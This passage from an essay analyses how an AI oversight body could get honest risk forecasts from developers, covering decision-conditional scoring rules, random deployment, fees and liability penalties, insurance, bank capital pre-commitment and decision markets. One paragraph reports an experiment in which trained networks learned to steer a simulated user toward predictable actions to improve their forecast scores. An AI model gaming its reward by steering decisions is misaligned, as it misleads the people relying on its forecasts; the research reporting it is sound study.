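The score in this example is twice the probability given to what happened, minus the sum of the squared probabilities. The expert believes that solar has a 1/3 chance of making a profit, so the corrected forecast has an expected score of 5/9, compared with 3/9 for the old one. The lie therefore raises the expert's expected score by 2/9. It also leaves the company with a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5, even though the expert never cared which investment the company made.

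### What Othman and Sandholm proved

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. They studied a decision maker who always takes the option with the best forecast. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) summarises and extends their results.

They first showed that no score can make an expert strictly prefer honesty about every option if the forecasts determine the decision with no randomness. They therefore considered a weaker standard, quasi-strict properness, under which an expert never gains by lying and loses by lying about the option that the decision maker takes. The expert can still misreport the other options without penalty if that doesn't change the decision.

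A single expert can meet the weaker standard if its pay depends on how good the outcome is. One such rule pays 2s − s² after a success and −s² after a failure, where s is the reported probability of success. An honest expert then expects to earn s², which is higher for better options, so the rule is close to paying a commission for a good recommendation. In the energy example, the expert would expect to earn 0.16 from wind and 0.11 from solar, so it would recommend wind.

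The rule works only because it treats success and failure differently. Hudson (2024) reports in *Joint Scoring Rules* that Othman and Sandholm showed that no score that treats all outcomes alike can meet even the weaker standard. Their example uses the logarithmic rule and two options with success probabilities of 50% and 25%. If the expert is honest, the decision maker chooses the first option, and the expert expects a score of −0.69. If the expert claims that the first option has a 20% chance of success, the decision maker chooses the second, and the expert expects a higher score, −0.56, because the second option's outcome is easier to predict. This is less of a problem for an oversight body than for most decision makers, since it knows that harm is the bad outcome. And when harm is unlikely under every option, the safest option is also the most predictable.

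Finally, Othman and Sandholm show that no scoring rule can remove the kind of manipulation in the energy example when several experts revise a forecast in turn and the decision maker always takes the option with the best final forecast. Each expert wants the decision maker to choose the option whose forecast that expert corrected the most, even if that option is bad.

### Why every action needs some chance

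Chen and colleagues prove that scoring can make honest forecasts strictly better for the forecaster than dishonest ones in this setting if and only if every action has a positive probability of being chosen, whatever the final forecast is.

Suppose that some final forecast makes the body certain to refuse a system, and that two experts disagree only about this system's risk, which one puts at 3% and the other at 40%. Every payment depends on an action the body might take, and the experts agree about all of those. They therefore expect the same payment from any report, so the best report for one is also the best for the other. The same report can't be honest for both, so at least one expert has no strict incentive to be honest.

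The proof that chance is sufficient has the body divide the score for each action by the probability of taking it. An action with a one-in-ten chance then earns ten times the normal score one time in ten, which averages out to the normal score. An expert therefore expects the same total as if the body took every action and scored every forecast, so it can't gain by making one action more likely than another.

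Chen and colleagues compare the body to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant is likely to mark, they will neglect the others. They will prepare equally for every question if each has some chance of being marked and those less likely to be marked count for proportionately more when they are.

The body doesn't have to announce its probabilities in advance. It can read the final forecast, choose any probabilities above zero, and divide the scores by those probabilities, as long as the experts expect it to do so. But choosing at random without the right division can make the problem worse. In an example from Chen and Kash, the decision maker chooses between two options forecast at 80% and 70%, with probabilities proportional to those forecasts. Under a score that would keep a single expert honest, a trader who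 agrees with both figures does best by changing each to 75%, so the decision maker can't see which option is better.

### The exception for a single expert

The theorem requires honesty to be the best strategy whatever decision other people's later forecasts lead to. There is a small exception for a single expert, who knows that the body will act on the expert's own report.

The picture of the bowl-shaped curve shows how small it is. The slope of the line that touches the curve at r is the difference that harm makes to the expert's expected payment. If the body deploys after report r with probability a(r), then

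a(r) × (payment if harm occurs − payment if no harm occurs) = G′(r)

If the body never deploys after report r, the left side is zero, so the curve must be flat at r. A strictly convex curve is flat at one point at most. The body can therefore refuse with certainty after at most one reported probability, such as exactly 100%, and must deploy with some positive probability after every other report.

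Chen and colleagues prove the general version, in which any forecast that rules out an action has others arbitrarily close to it that don't. They doubt that the exception is useful in practice. It would let an approval body refuse a system reported as certain to cause harm, but not one with a reported risk of 99%.

### What it costs to deploy refused systems at random

Refusing a system has no uncertain outcome to forecast, so the body can still approve every system with a reported risk of 1% or less. It only has to deploy some of the systems it would rather refuse. If it deploys one in a thousand of these, it multiplies the forecast scores for the deployed ones by a thousand.

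The harm this causes is easy to calculate. Suppose a trouble-free deployment benefits the public by $100 million and a harmful one costs it $9.9 billion, which gives the 1% threshold. Deploying a system with a 3% risk then costs the public $200 million on average: $297 million in expected harm, less $97 million in expected benefit. The table shows what happens with different chances of deployment, for an honest assessor who believes 3% under the Brier rule with K at $1 million:

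| Chance of deployment after refusal | Penalty if the system causes harm | Average public loss per refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $9.4 million | $20 million |
| 1 in 100 | $94 million | $2 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $941 million | $200,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $941 billion | $200 |

Cutting the chance that a refused system is deployed to a tenth also cuts the public's average loss to a tenth, but it makes the penalty ten times as large. The riskiest systems cost the public the most. If the chance of deployment is one in a thousand, each refused system with a 40% risk costs the public $3.9 million on average. The body could give such systems a lower chance of deployment, but it would have to scale up their scores by the same factor.

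The expert's ability to pay therefore limits how rare deployment can be. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues calculate the lowest workable probability for a decision maker with a limited budget by dividing the largest payment before scaling by the budget. By the same calculation, if an assessor can pay at most $100 million and K is $1 million, the body has to deploy at least one refused system in a hundred. The body could add a fee so that it pays the assessor instead, but then it would face the rare, enormous payments itself. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that passes this risk to a third party.

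Insuring the body doesn't help a risk-averse assessor, whose own payments still vary just as much. Risk aversion already distorts reports under an ordinary proper score, and multiplying payments by a thousand makes the distortion severe. Suppose an assessor is as risk-averse as the developer in the coin-toss example and believes the risk is 3%, and the body uses the logarithmic rule with K at $10 million. If the assessor reports 1%, the body approves the system, and the possible penalties are as bad for the assessor as a sure loss of about $1.5 million. Any report above 1% exposes it to scores a thousand times as large, and even the best of these reports, about 42%, is as bad as a sure loss of about $336 million. The assessor therefore reports 1%, although it has no stake in approval.

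Paying in lottery tickets would remove the effect of caution but not the need for scaling. A chance of winning can't exceed 100%, so the body can't multiply it by a thousand after a refusal and would have to divide the scores of approved systems by a thousand instead. With a $1 billion prize, honestly reporting 3% rather than 1% would then add about $400 to the assessor's expected winnings, down from $400,000.

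### Whether a body could keep its promise

Even if everyone could afford the payments, the body would sometimes have to deploy a system it had good reason to think dangerous. Chen and colleagues give the example of a project manager who has to risk hiring the slower of two programmers to keep the forecasts honest. They call this "simply not credible behavior". Hudson adds that people often can't commit to sufficiently bad actions and may not know the exact probability that they will take each action.

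A public draw would be a simple remedy for the second difficulty, because it would fix the probability. But no draw can force officials to deploy a system after an honest assessor has told them it has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. They would then have a duty to the public to ignore the result, and a court might well order them to.

Experts who expect this will change their reports. Suppose an assessor thinks the body will ignore half of the draws that call for deployment. If the assessor believes the risk is 0.5% and says so, it expects a penalty of $4,975 under the Brier rule with K at $1 million. If it reports just over 1%, it expects a penalty of only about $2,500, because the body will skip half of the scoring it should do. The assessor will therefore exaggerate the risk, and the body will refuse a safe system.

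Random deployment is more plausible for harms that are small and reversible, such as faults in an internal tool that a company can switch off. It is also cheaper near the threshold, since deploying a system with a 1.1% risk costs the public $10 million on average, a twentieth of the cost at 3%. A body could randomize mostly among such borderline cases, but it would then learn little about whether developers report higher risks honestly.

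### Limited releases

A more acceptable way to observe outcomes is to release a doubtful system to a few users, for a short time or with extra monitoring. The approving body doesn't have to decide anything at random, and it can stop the release at the first sign of trouble.

Suppose full deployment has a 3% risk, which comes from many separate uses that each have the same tiny chance of causing harm. A release with a thousandth of the use then has a risk of about 0.003%, the same as from deploying the whole system one time in a thousand.

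It also has the same drawback. If a developer falsely claims that the full risk is 1%, it has to report about 0.001% for the limited release. Under the logarithmic rule, that lie lowers its expected score by about a thousandth as much as the equivalent lie about a full deployment, because nearly every small release ends without harm, whatever the true risk. The body therefore has to make K about a thousand times as large.

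A limited release also tests a different forecast from the one the body needs. In the theorem, releasing a system to a thousand people and releasing it to everyone are different actions. If the body will never take the second action, a developer can forecast the first honestly and say anything about the second. Boeken and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that a score can reward accuracy about the action taken and still let a forecaster gain by misreporting another. The body could use its own formula to convert one risk into the other, but it would then be relying on its own judgement about how risk grows with the size of the release.

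For some harms, a limited trial is a fairly safe guide to what would happen after a full release. If an AI system gives dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations, a trial with ten million conversations should reveal it. Other harms appear only when many people depend on a system, or after criminals have had months to experiment with it. Trusted testers are unlikely to include someone who would use a model to make a weapon, and if they do, that person may cause as much damage as they would after a full release. A developer that knows the trial will decide its approval may also take more care during the trial than afterwards.

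Limited releases are therefore useful mainly for scoring forecasts of frequent harms that grow steadily with use. For rarer harms, they can still supply near misses and other warning signs, but scoring forecasts against those means using a proxy for the harm.

### Using several experts instead of chance

If several assessors report at the same time, their uncertainty about one another's reports can partly replace a random draw. In the main mechanism that York and colleagues propose, advisers report on each borrower without seeing one another's answers, and the lender combines the answers and follows a fixed rule. Honesty is strictly best for every adviser if the others' reports might secure the loan whatever that adviser says. An adviser who thinks a borrower is a bad risk then has to consider that the lender may still make the loan and score the adviser's forecast.

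That condition is demanding when the threshold is low. If the body averages the reports and approves at 1% or less, one assessor who reports certain harm must not be able to block approval. Each assessor's weight then has to be below 1%, so the body needs more than a hundred assessors. If it used the median, three would be enough, because two low reports keep the median low whatever the third is. But if a system is obviously dangerous, each assessor will think the other two are very unlikely to pass it. The incentive to report 40% rather than 20% is then strict in theory but may be worth only a few cents.

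Hudson removes the reward for steering the decision by making experts compete. Each of two experts is paid its own score minus the other's, so their payments always add up to zero. Suppose both know the true risk and the body approves if either reports 1% or less. If the risk is 3% and one reports 1%, the other can report 3% and profit from that error. If the risk is 0.5% and both report 2%, either can instead report 0.5%, obtain approval and expect the higher score. When both are honest, each expects to receive zero whatever the body decides, so neither gains by changing the decision.

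Hudson proves that this leads the decision maker to the best action, and that no other kind of score can do so while treating all outcomes alike. The decision maker can also get honest forecasts for some actions it doesn't prefer by choosing randomly among the actions it would be willing to take, without risking a catastrophic one. Forecasts for the actions it rules out are not guaranteed to be honest.

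Hudson also trained small neural networks to forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated user, who chose one based on the forecasts. Networks trained in the ordinary way became more accurate about the action the user chose but less accurate overall, because they learned to steer the user towards predictable actions. Networks trained to compete did not learn to steer, and their users did better. Hudson let training account for how each forecast changed the user's choice, which made steering easy to learn. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often steering would arise by accident.

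The theory assumes that the competing experts care only about their scores and know the same things, but an outside assessor rarely knows as much as the developer.

### Why the developer's stake remains

*Decision-conditional* scores solve the problem of missing outcomes, but they don't stop a developer from wanting approval. The methods for keeping advice honest when it determines what gets observed are not interchangeable for approvals, although *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists random decisions, Boutilier's compensation, proxy outcomes and competition between forecasters as if they were. Random deployment barely reduces the developer's stake in being approved, and compensation doesn't reveal what a refused system would have done.

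The developer still weighs the expected value of deployment, B × a(r), against the expected score it loses by misreporting. Dividing scores by the probability of deployment keeps that expected loss the same when the body can't observe every outcome, but it doesn't change how much the developer gains from deployment. If the body deploys every system that passes and one in a thousand of those that don't, passing rather than failing is still worth $99.9 million to a developer with a $100 million stake.

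Under the Brier rule, K would therefore still have to be about $250 billion to stop a developer who believes the risk is 3% from reporting 1%. The body would also have to multiply the score by a thousand after a refusal. A developer that reported honestly, was refused, was selected in the draw and then caused harm would owe about $235 trillion.

With compensation, the body charges the developer $100 million whenever the developer deploys the system, whether through approval or through the draw. K can then be $1 million again. The penalty after an unlucky draw can still reach $941 million, and the body still has to know the stake and honour the draw.

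A body that needs only the right decision can skip the draw. It leaves refused forecasts unscored, pays the $9,900 fee to approved developers and charges them the $100 million. A developer who believes the risk is p, and p is above the threshold, then loses

K × (1 − 2t) × (p − t)

by reporting t instead of accepting refusal. For a belief of 3%, that is $19,600, or 49 times the $400 it would lose if the body could score refused forecasts too. Honest developers now avoid the score altogether when the body refuses them, so refusal is a better alternative to lying than it was before.

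The difference is largest close to the threshold, because the loss from lying grows with the square of the lie under the Brier rule but in direct proportion to it when the body scores only approved forecasts and scales the fee up with K. Suppose the body's charge is $10 million too low and K is $10 billion. Under the Brier rule, with every forecast scored, developers who believe the risk is as high as 4.2% still gain by reporting 1%. Under the other rule, the limit is about 1.1%.

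The body gives up any reliable information about how dangerous the refused systems are. The reported number also has less effect on what the developer pays. With K at $10 billion, an approved developer whose system causes harm pays about $9.8 billion if it reported 1% and $10 billion if it reported zero. Nearly all of the deterrent comes from having to pay after harm, and the body could demand that payment without asking for a probability.

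## Making the developer pay for harm

An oversight body that won't deploy dangerous systems at random can't get honest forecasts for every option, but it can still get good advice about which option to take. Chen and colleagues show this with their example of a company choosing between solar and wind. The company asks one expert which investment to choose, rather than asking for forecasts, and offers the expert a percentage of its profit. The expert earns most by naming the investment it believes will be more profitable, so the company can follow the advice.

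Chen and colleagues prove that a payment rule can reward the best recommendation in this way if and only if a convex function can represent the decision maker's preferences. This condition excludes a decision maker who would rather toss a coin between two options than take either one. A body that wants the highest average benefit to the public always meets the condition.

### What shares in the outcome can reveal

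In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe every payment rule that leads an expert to recommend the best option and honestly report what to expect from it. Each rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's payoff, as when a firm pays an adviser in stock.

If the payment also rewarded accuracy about other things, the expert would favour predictable options, as in Othman and Sandholm's example. But shares can still reveal one number, the payoff the expert expects. If the price rises with each share, the expert keeps buying until the next one costs more than it expects a share to pay, so how many it buys shows the payoff it expects.

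The decision maker reliably learns only the average payoff of the option the expert recommends, and nothing about the other options. Suppose one AI system has a 0.5% chance of causing $9.9 billion of harm and another has a 0.05% chance of causing $99.9 billion. If each brings the public $100 million when nothing goes wrong, both are worth about $50 million on average, and no rule of this kind gives the expert a strict incentive to report truthfully which of the two risks a system poses. If the only possible outcomes are no harm and harm of a known size, the average payoff does determine the probability of harm.

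Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the result to several experts. In general, no expert may hold a position that pays off when the project fails, because that expert would gain by recommending a bad option. The body also can't pay experts according to how much they change its mind. An expert whose information turns out to be useless still expects to earn something from its shares.

### A penalty in place of a forecast

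Oesterheld and Conitzer's expert has no stake of its own. A developer gains B from approval whether or not harm follows, so the body has to turn that gain into something like a share in the public's payoff. It can do this by charging a fee F on approval and a further payment L if harm occurs. (Earlier, L stood for the public's loss from harm. Here it is what the developer pays.) The developer then expects approval to bring it

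B − F − pL

and applies only if

p ≤ (B − F)/L

The body doesn't need to ask for a probability, because developers who estimate their risk to be above the cutoff expect to lose money and don't apply. With no fee, the cutoff equals the threshold t when the payment for harm, L, is B/t, where B is the value of approval to the developer. If approval is worth $100 million, L is $10 billion at a threshold of 1% and $1 trillion at a threshold of 0.01%.

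With a $10 billion penalty for harm, the developer gains $100 million from a trouble-free deployment and loses $9.9 billion from a harmful one. These amounts equal the public's gains and losses in the earlier example. The reserve rule also needs an extra penalty of at least B/t, but it requires developers to understate their risk and the body to score refused systems.

A fee can make the penalty smaller. If the body charges $90 million on approval, a penalty of $1 billion gives the same 1% cutoff, and the developer in effect holds a tenth of a share. The drawback is that the body has to know more precisely what approval is worth. The table shows four pairs that all give a cutoff of 1% if the stake is $100 million, and what happens if the stake is different:

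| Fee | Penalty after harm | Cutoff if the stake is $80 million | Cutoff if the stake is $120 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| $50 million | $5 billion | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| $80 million | $2 billion | 0% | 2% |
| $90 million | $1 billion | Nobody applies | 3% |

The error in the cutoff equals the error in the stake divided by the penalty L, so if the penalty is a tenth as large, the same error in the stake makes the cutoff error ten times as large. If the fee took the whole stake and there were no penalty, the body would be using a compensation rule again, which works only if the charge is exactly right.

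A smaller penalty also gives the developer less reason to make its system safer. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and would lower the risk from 0.9% to 0.1%. Under the $10 billion penalty, the safeguard saves the developer an average of $80 million in penalties, which is also what it saves the public in harm. Under the $1 billion penalty, it saves the developer only $8 million, so the developer leaves it out.

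The advantage of a fee is that it deters cautious developers less. Under the $10 billion penalty, the developer in the earlier coin-toss example would apply only if it believed the risk was below about 0.0005%, or one in 200,000. With the $90 million fee and the $1 billion penalty, it would apply if it believed the risk was no more than about 0.58%.

### Letting the developer choose its penalty

With a single fee and penalty, the body learns only that an applicant's belief is below the cutoff. It can learn more by offering several pairs and letting the developer choose, which is another way of selling shares at rising prices. Here is a menu for a stake of $100 million and a threshold of 1%:

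| Fee | Penalty after harm | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 billion | Developers who believe the risk is below 0.1% |
| $10 million | $10 billion | Those who believe it is between 0.1% and 0.5% |
| $20 million | $8 billion | Those who believe it is between 0.5% and 1% |

Moving from the first pair to the second costs the developer $10 million and removes $10 billion of its penalty, so it is worth doing only if the developer believes the risk is above 0.1% ($10 million divided by $10 billion). Moving to the third pair costs another $10 million and removes another $2 billion, so it is worth doing only if the developer believes the risk is above 0.5%. A developer that believes the risk is exactly 1% expects to pay $20 million plus 1% of $8 billion, which is the full $100 million. A developer that believes the risk is higher does better by not applying.

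Adding more pairs narrows the ranges, and a continuous menu would reveal the probability itself. Once a developer has decided to apply, its choice of pair doesn't depend on what approval is worth to it, because every pair brings the same approval. The body can trust the choice even if it misjudges the stake. But the stake does affect who applies. If it were really $120 million, developers would choose the third pair at risks of up to 1.25%, and the body would approve some developers it wanted to refuse. Cowgill's theorem implies that some flaw of this kind is unavoidable when stakes vary.

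### Companies that cannot pay

These figures hold only if the developer can pay the penalty. A company with $2 billion to lose treats a $10 billion penalty as a $2 billion one, since it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. It therefore applies at any risk up to 5%, and raising the penalty to $100 billion would not change that. The menu also stops working, because this company would lose $2 billion after harm under every pair. It picks the pair with no fee, however high it believes the risk is.

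The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who can't pay for all the harm they may cause take too little care and do too many dangerous things. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses they wouldn't otherwise have to pay.

A fee helps here because the developer pays it before anything goes wrong. If the developer still has $2 billion to lose after paying, a fee of $80 million brings the cutoff back to 1%, but the body then has to know accurately how much the developer has to lose.

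Uncertain enforcement has the same effect as limited wealth. If a developer thinks it will have to pay after only half of all harms, perhaps because nobody can prove what caused them, a $10 billion penalty deters it no more than a certain $5 billion one would, and it applies at risks of up to 2%. Delay weakens the penalty further. (Licences that pay according to test results avoid the wait, but they rely on the tests to stand in for harm.)

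The limit is much tighter inside a company. A team leader who gains $1 million from a release, and could lose at most $3 million in bonuses and deferred pay if the product caused harm, would favour release at any risk of harm up to 33%. A board can make the company's whole value depend on avoiding harm, but it can't make the people who write the risk estimate bear much of the loss.

### Bonds, insurance and pooled liability

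One remedy is to make the developer deposit the penalty in advance. A $10 billion bond would remove the bankruptcy problem, but few companies could raise the money. Even if a developer could borrow it at only five percentage points more than the deposit earned, the bond would cost $500 million a year, five times what approval is worth. A $1 billion bond is more practical and would cost $50 million a year on the same terms. Since the developer pays that cost whether or not harm occurs, a body requiring the bond for one year would lower its fee from $90 million to $40 million to keep the cutoff at 1%. For harms that may take several years to appear, the bond would have to be held longer, and its cost alone would soon exceed the value of approval.

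Compulsory insurance is cheaper to hold than a bond. Suppose the company with $2 billion has to insure the other $8 billion of its penalty. If the insurer knows the risk, p, and charges p × $8 billion, the company's expected cost is p × $10 billion, so it applies only if p is 1% or less. But if the insurer can't tell developers apart and charges them all for a 0.5% risk, the premium is a flat $40 million, and the company applies at any risk up to 3%.

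With insurance, the insurer therefore has to find out p. An insurer has some advantages over a regulator, since it loses money when it underestimates a risk and gains only the premium from the release. It can also offer its own menu, with a lower premium for customers who agree to pay more of any loss themselves. But a customer with $2 billion can't credibly agree to pay more than that, and an insurer can go bankrupt too.

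Nuclear power is the main precedent for a harm too large for one company to cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, US operators must buy private insurance, now about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount and leaves anything further to Congress. The operator at fault pays the same amount per reactor into the shared fund as the others, so the fund does more to compensate victims than to make any one operator careful.

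How a pool splits a penalty strongly affects what its members will reveal. Suppose a release is worth $100 million to its developer and the penalty for causing harm is $10 billion. If ten AI companies shared the penalty equally, the one that caused the harm would pay only $1 billion and would want to release systems with a risk of up to 10%. If it instead had to pay the first $2 billion itself and the other nine shared the remaining $8 billion, releasing a system with a 3% risk would cost each of the nine about $27 million on average, or $240 million together, so they would have good reason to object. The ten companies as a group would gain from a release only if its risk were below 1%, which is the right cutoff.

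A pool that could refuse cover for a release might therefore make good decisions, if its members could inspect one another's systems. Rivals know more about AI than ordinary insurers do, but they may also want to block a competitor's good product, or go easy on one another in the hope of the same treatment. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry set up an institute that sends teams to inspect its members' plants, but nuclear operators mostly don't compete for one another's customers, whereas AI companies do.

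In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist propose an insurer that frontier AI companies would own jointly. The insurer would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool safety research. They argue that ordinary liability won't be enough, because courts are slow and ill-equipped, and most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

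### What insurers will cover in 2026

The insurance market is some way from filling this role. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies. Regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to reporting by The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, and the first exclusions took effect in January. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that such exclusions were still spreading, including to policies that cover professional mistakes.

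*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, add-ons and sets of exclusions. It found that insurers now explicitly cover some losses and exclude others, while older policies leave it unclear whether a third group is covered. A few specialist insurers write AI liability cover, but Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* says their approaches have little in common. It attributes this to the lack of independent evaluation of AI models, which leaves underwriters "pricing uncertainty instead of risk". Without such evaluation, an insurer can charge only a flat premium or one based on the developer's own account of its risk.

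Most of these policies protect businesses that use AI, but developers have a similar problem. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic had warned, in the filing for its stock market listing, that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Anthropic also disclosed that insurance hadn't fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A law that required developers to insure against a $10 billion penalty might therefore stop safe releases along with dangerous ones, because nobody would sell the insurance.

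Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants government to help build a stronger insurance market, mainly so that more businesses will adopt AI. That wouldn't necessarily make premiums a good measure of risk. If the government subsidised cover or took on the largest losses without charging for the risk, more developers could buy insurance, but their premiums would reflect the danger of their systems less accurately.

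### Letting banks set their own capital

The Federal Reserve Board considered a rule for banks that worked much like the menu of fees and penalties. It asked for comments on the rule, which it called the pre-commitment approach, in *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995). A bank would choose how much capital to hold against trading losses over the next few months. If its losses exceeded that amount, it would face a penalty, such as a fine, a higher capital requirement or limits on its trading.

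The Board wanted an alternative to backtested models, partly because nobody can estimate the size of rare losses precisely. Under pre-commitment, the regulator wouldn't have to approve a model. The bank could also use knowledge that no model contains, such as how quickly its traders could cut a losing position.

Kobayakawa (1998), in *Designing Incentive-Compatible Regulation in Banking*, sets out the bank's choice. Let η be the cost of holding another dollar of capital and ρ the fine for each dollar by which losses exceed the chosen amount. The bank adds capital until

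probability of exceeding the commitment = η/ρ

The bank's chosen chance of a breach is its cost of capital divided by the fine rate, which has the same form as the cutoff B/L for a developer. If capital costs two cents per dollar for the quarter and the fine is $2 per dollar of excess loss, the bank chooses enough capital to leave a 1% chance of a breach. If capital costs four cents and the fine is the same, it chooses a 2% chance.

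The New York Clearing House, an association of large banks, organised a four-quarter trial with ten banks, starting in October 1996. None lost more than it had committed. Considine (1998), in *Pilot Exercise*, reports that the banks concluded the approach was a viable alternative to the existing rules, and that their commitments were generally well below what those rules would have required. After the first quarter, Considine, the association's president, had said the banks were conservative because they didn't want their peers or regulators to see them exceed their commitments (American Banker, *Precommitment System For Market-Risk Capital Said to Succeed*).

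The trial was too easy to show much. Parkinson (1998), who worked at the Federal Reserve, noted in *Commentary* that none of the banks made a trading loss in any of the four quarters, so they would have passed even if they had committed no capital. They also faced no fine, because the only penalty assumed in the trial was having to disclose a breach. The banks' quarterly trading profits ranged from 0.42 to 6.6 times the capital they had committed. That range could reflect real differences in risk or very different views of how much capital is enough, and a year without losses can't show which.

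The theory had problems too. As the example with four-cent capital suggests, the right fine depends on each bank's own costs and opportunities, which regulators can't observe. Kupiec and O'Brien, who developed the original proposal, acknowledged this in *Deposit Insurance, Bank Incentives, and the Design of Regulatory Policy* (1998). *The Pre-Commitment Approach in a Model of Regulatory Banking Capital* (Prescott, 1997) found that the proposal's fines were inefficient and might have to be high. Kobayakawa showed that under a single fine rate, riskier banks may commit less capital than safer ones. He measures risk by how much a bank's returns vary, and a bank with more variable returns can still be less likely to suffer an extreme loss. He suggested offering banks a menu of capital levels and fine rates, but Parkinson replied that regulators would need the same missing information to design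 the menu.

Limited liability was another difficulty. Kupiec and O'Brien (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach*, point out that a regulator can't collect a fine from an insolvent bank, so the fine stops being a deterrent when the bank's losses are largest. The Board had asked whether it could deal with this by admitting only well-capitalised banks. It also wanted the power to suspend penalties when extreme price movements threatened the whole economy. Banks that expected a suspension would have had less reason to prepare for such movements.

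Daripa and Varotto (1998), in *Value at Risk and Precommitment*, object that the fine would fall on shareholders, but managers and traders decide how much risk to take. A trader who wants to become a star may take a large gamble because the worst the trader faces is losing a job. Shareholders can design pay to discourage this, but tighter control reduces their profit, so they choose to leave some of the risk in place.

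As of 1998, the Basel Committee was not actively considering the proposal, and regulators kept the backtested models that Begley and colleagues later studied. Daripa and Varotto had suggested a compromise under which a bank that breached its commitment would go on probation. For a fixed period, it would have to set its capital by a standard formula instead of choosing the amount itself. Parkinson favoured a similar plan, with a minimum level of capital for all banks.

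Probation could also work for AI developers, because losing future approvals is a penalty that doesn't require cash. Suppose the company with $2 billion also expected to earn $3 billion from later approvals, and would lose that income after a harmful release. It would then apply for approval only if the risk was 2% or less, instead of 5% or less. Probation helps least with a company that expects to fail unless its next product succeeds, since it has few later approvals to lose.

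## Decision markets on harm after approval

Even with fees and penalties, the developer, or an insurer that has to question the developer, still judges the risk. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that decision makers consult anyone willing to bet. In existing prediction markets, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 3 cents suggests that they put its probability at about 3%. In Hanson's decision markets, traders bet on what would happen if the decision maker took a particular action, and the prices help the decision maker choose whether to take it. He later used the name futarchy for a form of government in which elected representatives define national welfare and decision markets determine the policies.

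### Running a market on one approval

For a single approval, the market could work like this:

1. The oversight body defines the harm, for example more than $1 billion of damage within a year of release, and names someone to judge whether it has happened.
2. The body opens trading in a contract that pays $1 if it approves the system and harm follows.
3. At an announced time, the body reads the price. It approves the system if the price is 1 cent or less, and otherwise refuses it.
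4. If it refuses, it cancels every trade and returns the money. If it approves, it waits out the year and pays the winners.

Hanson's *Conditional Markets* shows how to build the cancellation into the assets traders exchange. In a market on approvals, a trader would swap $1 for two notes, one that pays $1 if the body approves and one that pays $1 if it refuses. The trader would then buy harm contracts using only the approval note. If the body refuses, the approval note and the harm contracts become worthless, but the trader can redeem the refusal note for $1.

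In Hanson's example, a decision market on whether to move troops needs two prices, one for the chance of war if the troops move and one for the chance if they stay. A market on approval needs only the price for the chance of harm if the system is approved, because an unreleased system does no harm.

### Paying traders to improve the last forecast

A market on one AI system might attract few traders, who could wait a long time for someone to take the other side of a bet. Hanson's solution is a market scoring rule, which *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) explains step by step. The body posts a starting forecast, and anyone can replace it with a new one. Each trader receives the new forecast's score minus the score of the one it replaced, so a trader who makes the forecast worse has to pay.

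Suppose the body uses the logarithmic rule with K at $1 million, and the current forecast is 1%. A trader who believes the risk is 3% raises the forecast to 3%. If the system goes into use and causes harm, the trader receives $1.1 million. If it goes into use and causes no harm, the trader pays $20,400. The trader expects to gain $13,200, which is the amount an ordinary forecaster with the same belief would expect to lose by reporting 1% instead of 3%.

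The body pays each trader the score of their forecast minus the score of the previous one. The intermediate scores cancel in the total, so however many people trade, the body pays only the difference between the first and last forecasts' scores and doesn't pay twice for the same information.

Most people find it easier to trade contracts than to submit forecasts. The same rule can run as an automated dealer that always quotes a price, and Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, give the formulas. If the dealer has sold h contracts on harm and n contracts on no harm, traders have paid it a total that rises and falls with

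C = K ln(e^(h/K) + e^(n/K))

and the price of a harm contract is

e^(h/K) / (e^(h/K) + e^(n/K))

K measures the depth of the market, so a larger K means it takes more money to move the price. With K at $1 million, a trader who wants to move the price of a harm contract from 3 cents to 1 cent has to buy about 1.12 million no-harm contracts for $1.10 million. The trader makes $20,400 if there is no harm and loses the $1.10 million if there is.

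### Why traders stop at the threshold

These payments reward honesty in an ordinary prediction market, but an approval market cancels all bets when the body refuses a system. Suppose the price is 0.5 cents just before trading closes, and the last trader, who has no earlier bets, believes the risk is 3%. If the trader raises the price to 3 cents, the body will refuse the system and the trader will earn nothing. Raising it only to 1 cent, the highest price at which the body still approves, brings an expected gain of $15,900. The trader therefore stops at 1 cent, and the body approves a system that the trader believes has three times the acceptable risk.

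Othman and Sandholm found this flaw in markets where the decision always follows the final forecast, and Chen and colleagues illustrated it with an example about solar and wind. It is especially awkward for a safety body, because the market pays nothing for the most important discovery, that a risk is serious enough to block approval.

Earlier bets change a trader's incentives. Someone who bought harm contracts at half a cent and now thinks they are worth 3 cents wants the body to approve the system, since a refusal would cancel a profitable bet. Someone who sold those contracts at half a cent and also thinks they are worth 3 cents wants a refusal, since it would cancel a losing bet. Whether the price ends up above or below 1 cent may then depend on which trader has more money left to trade.

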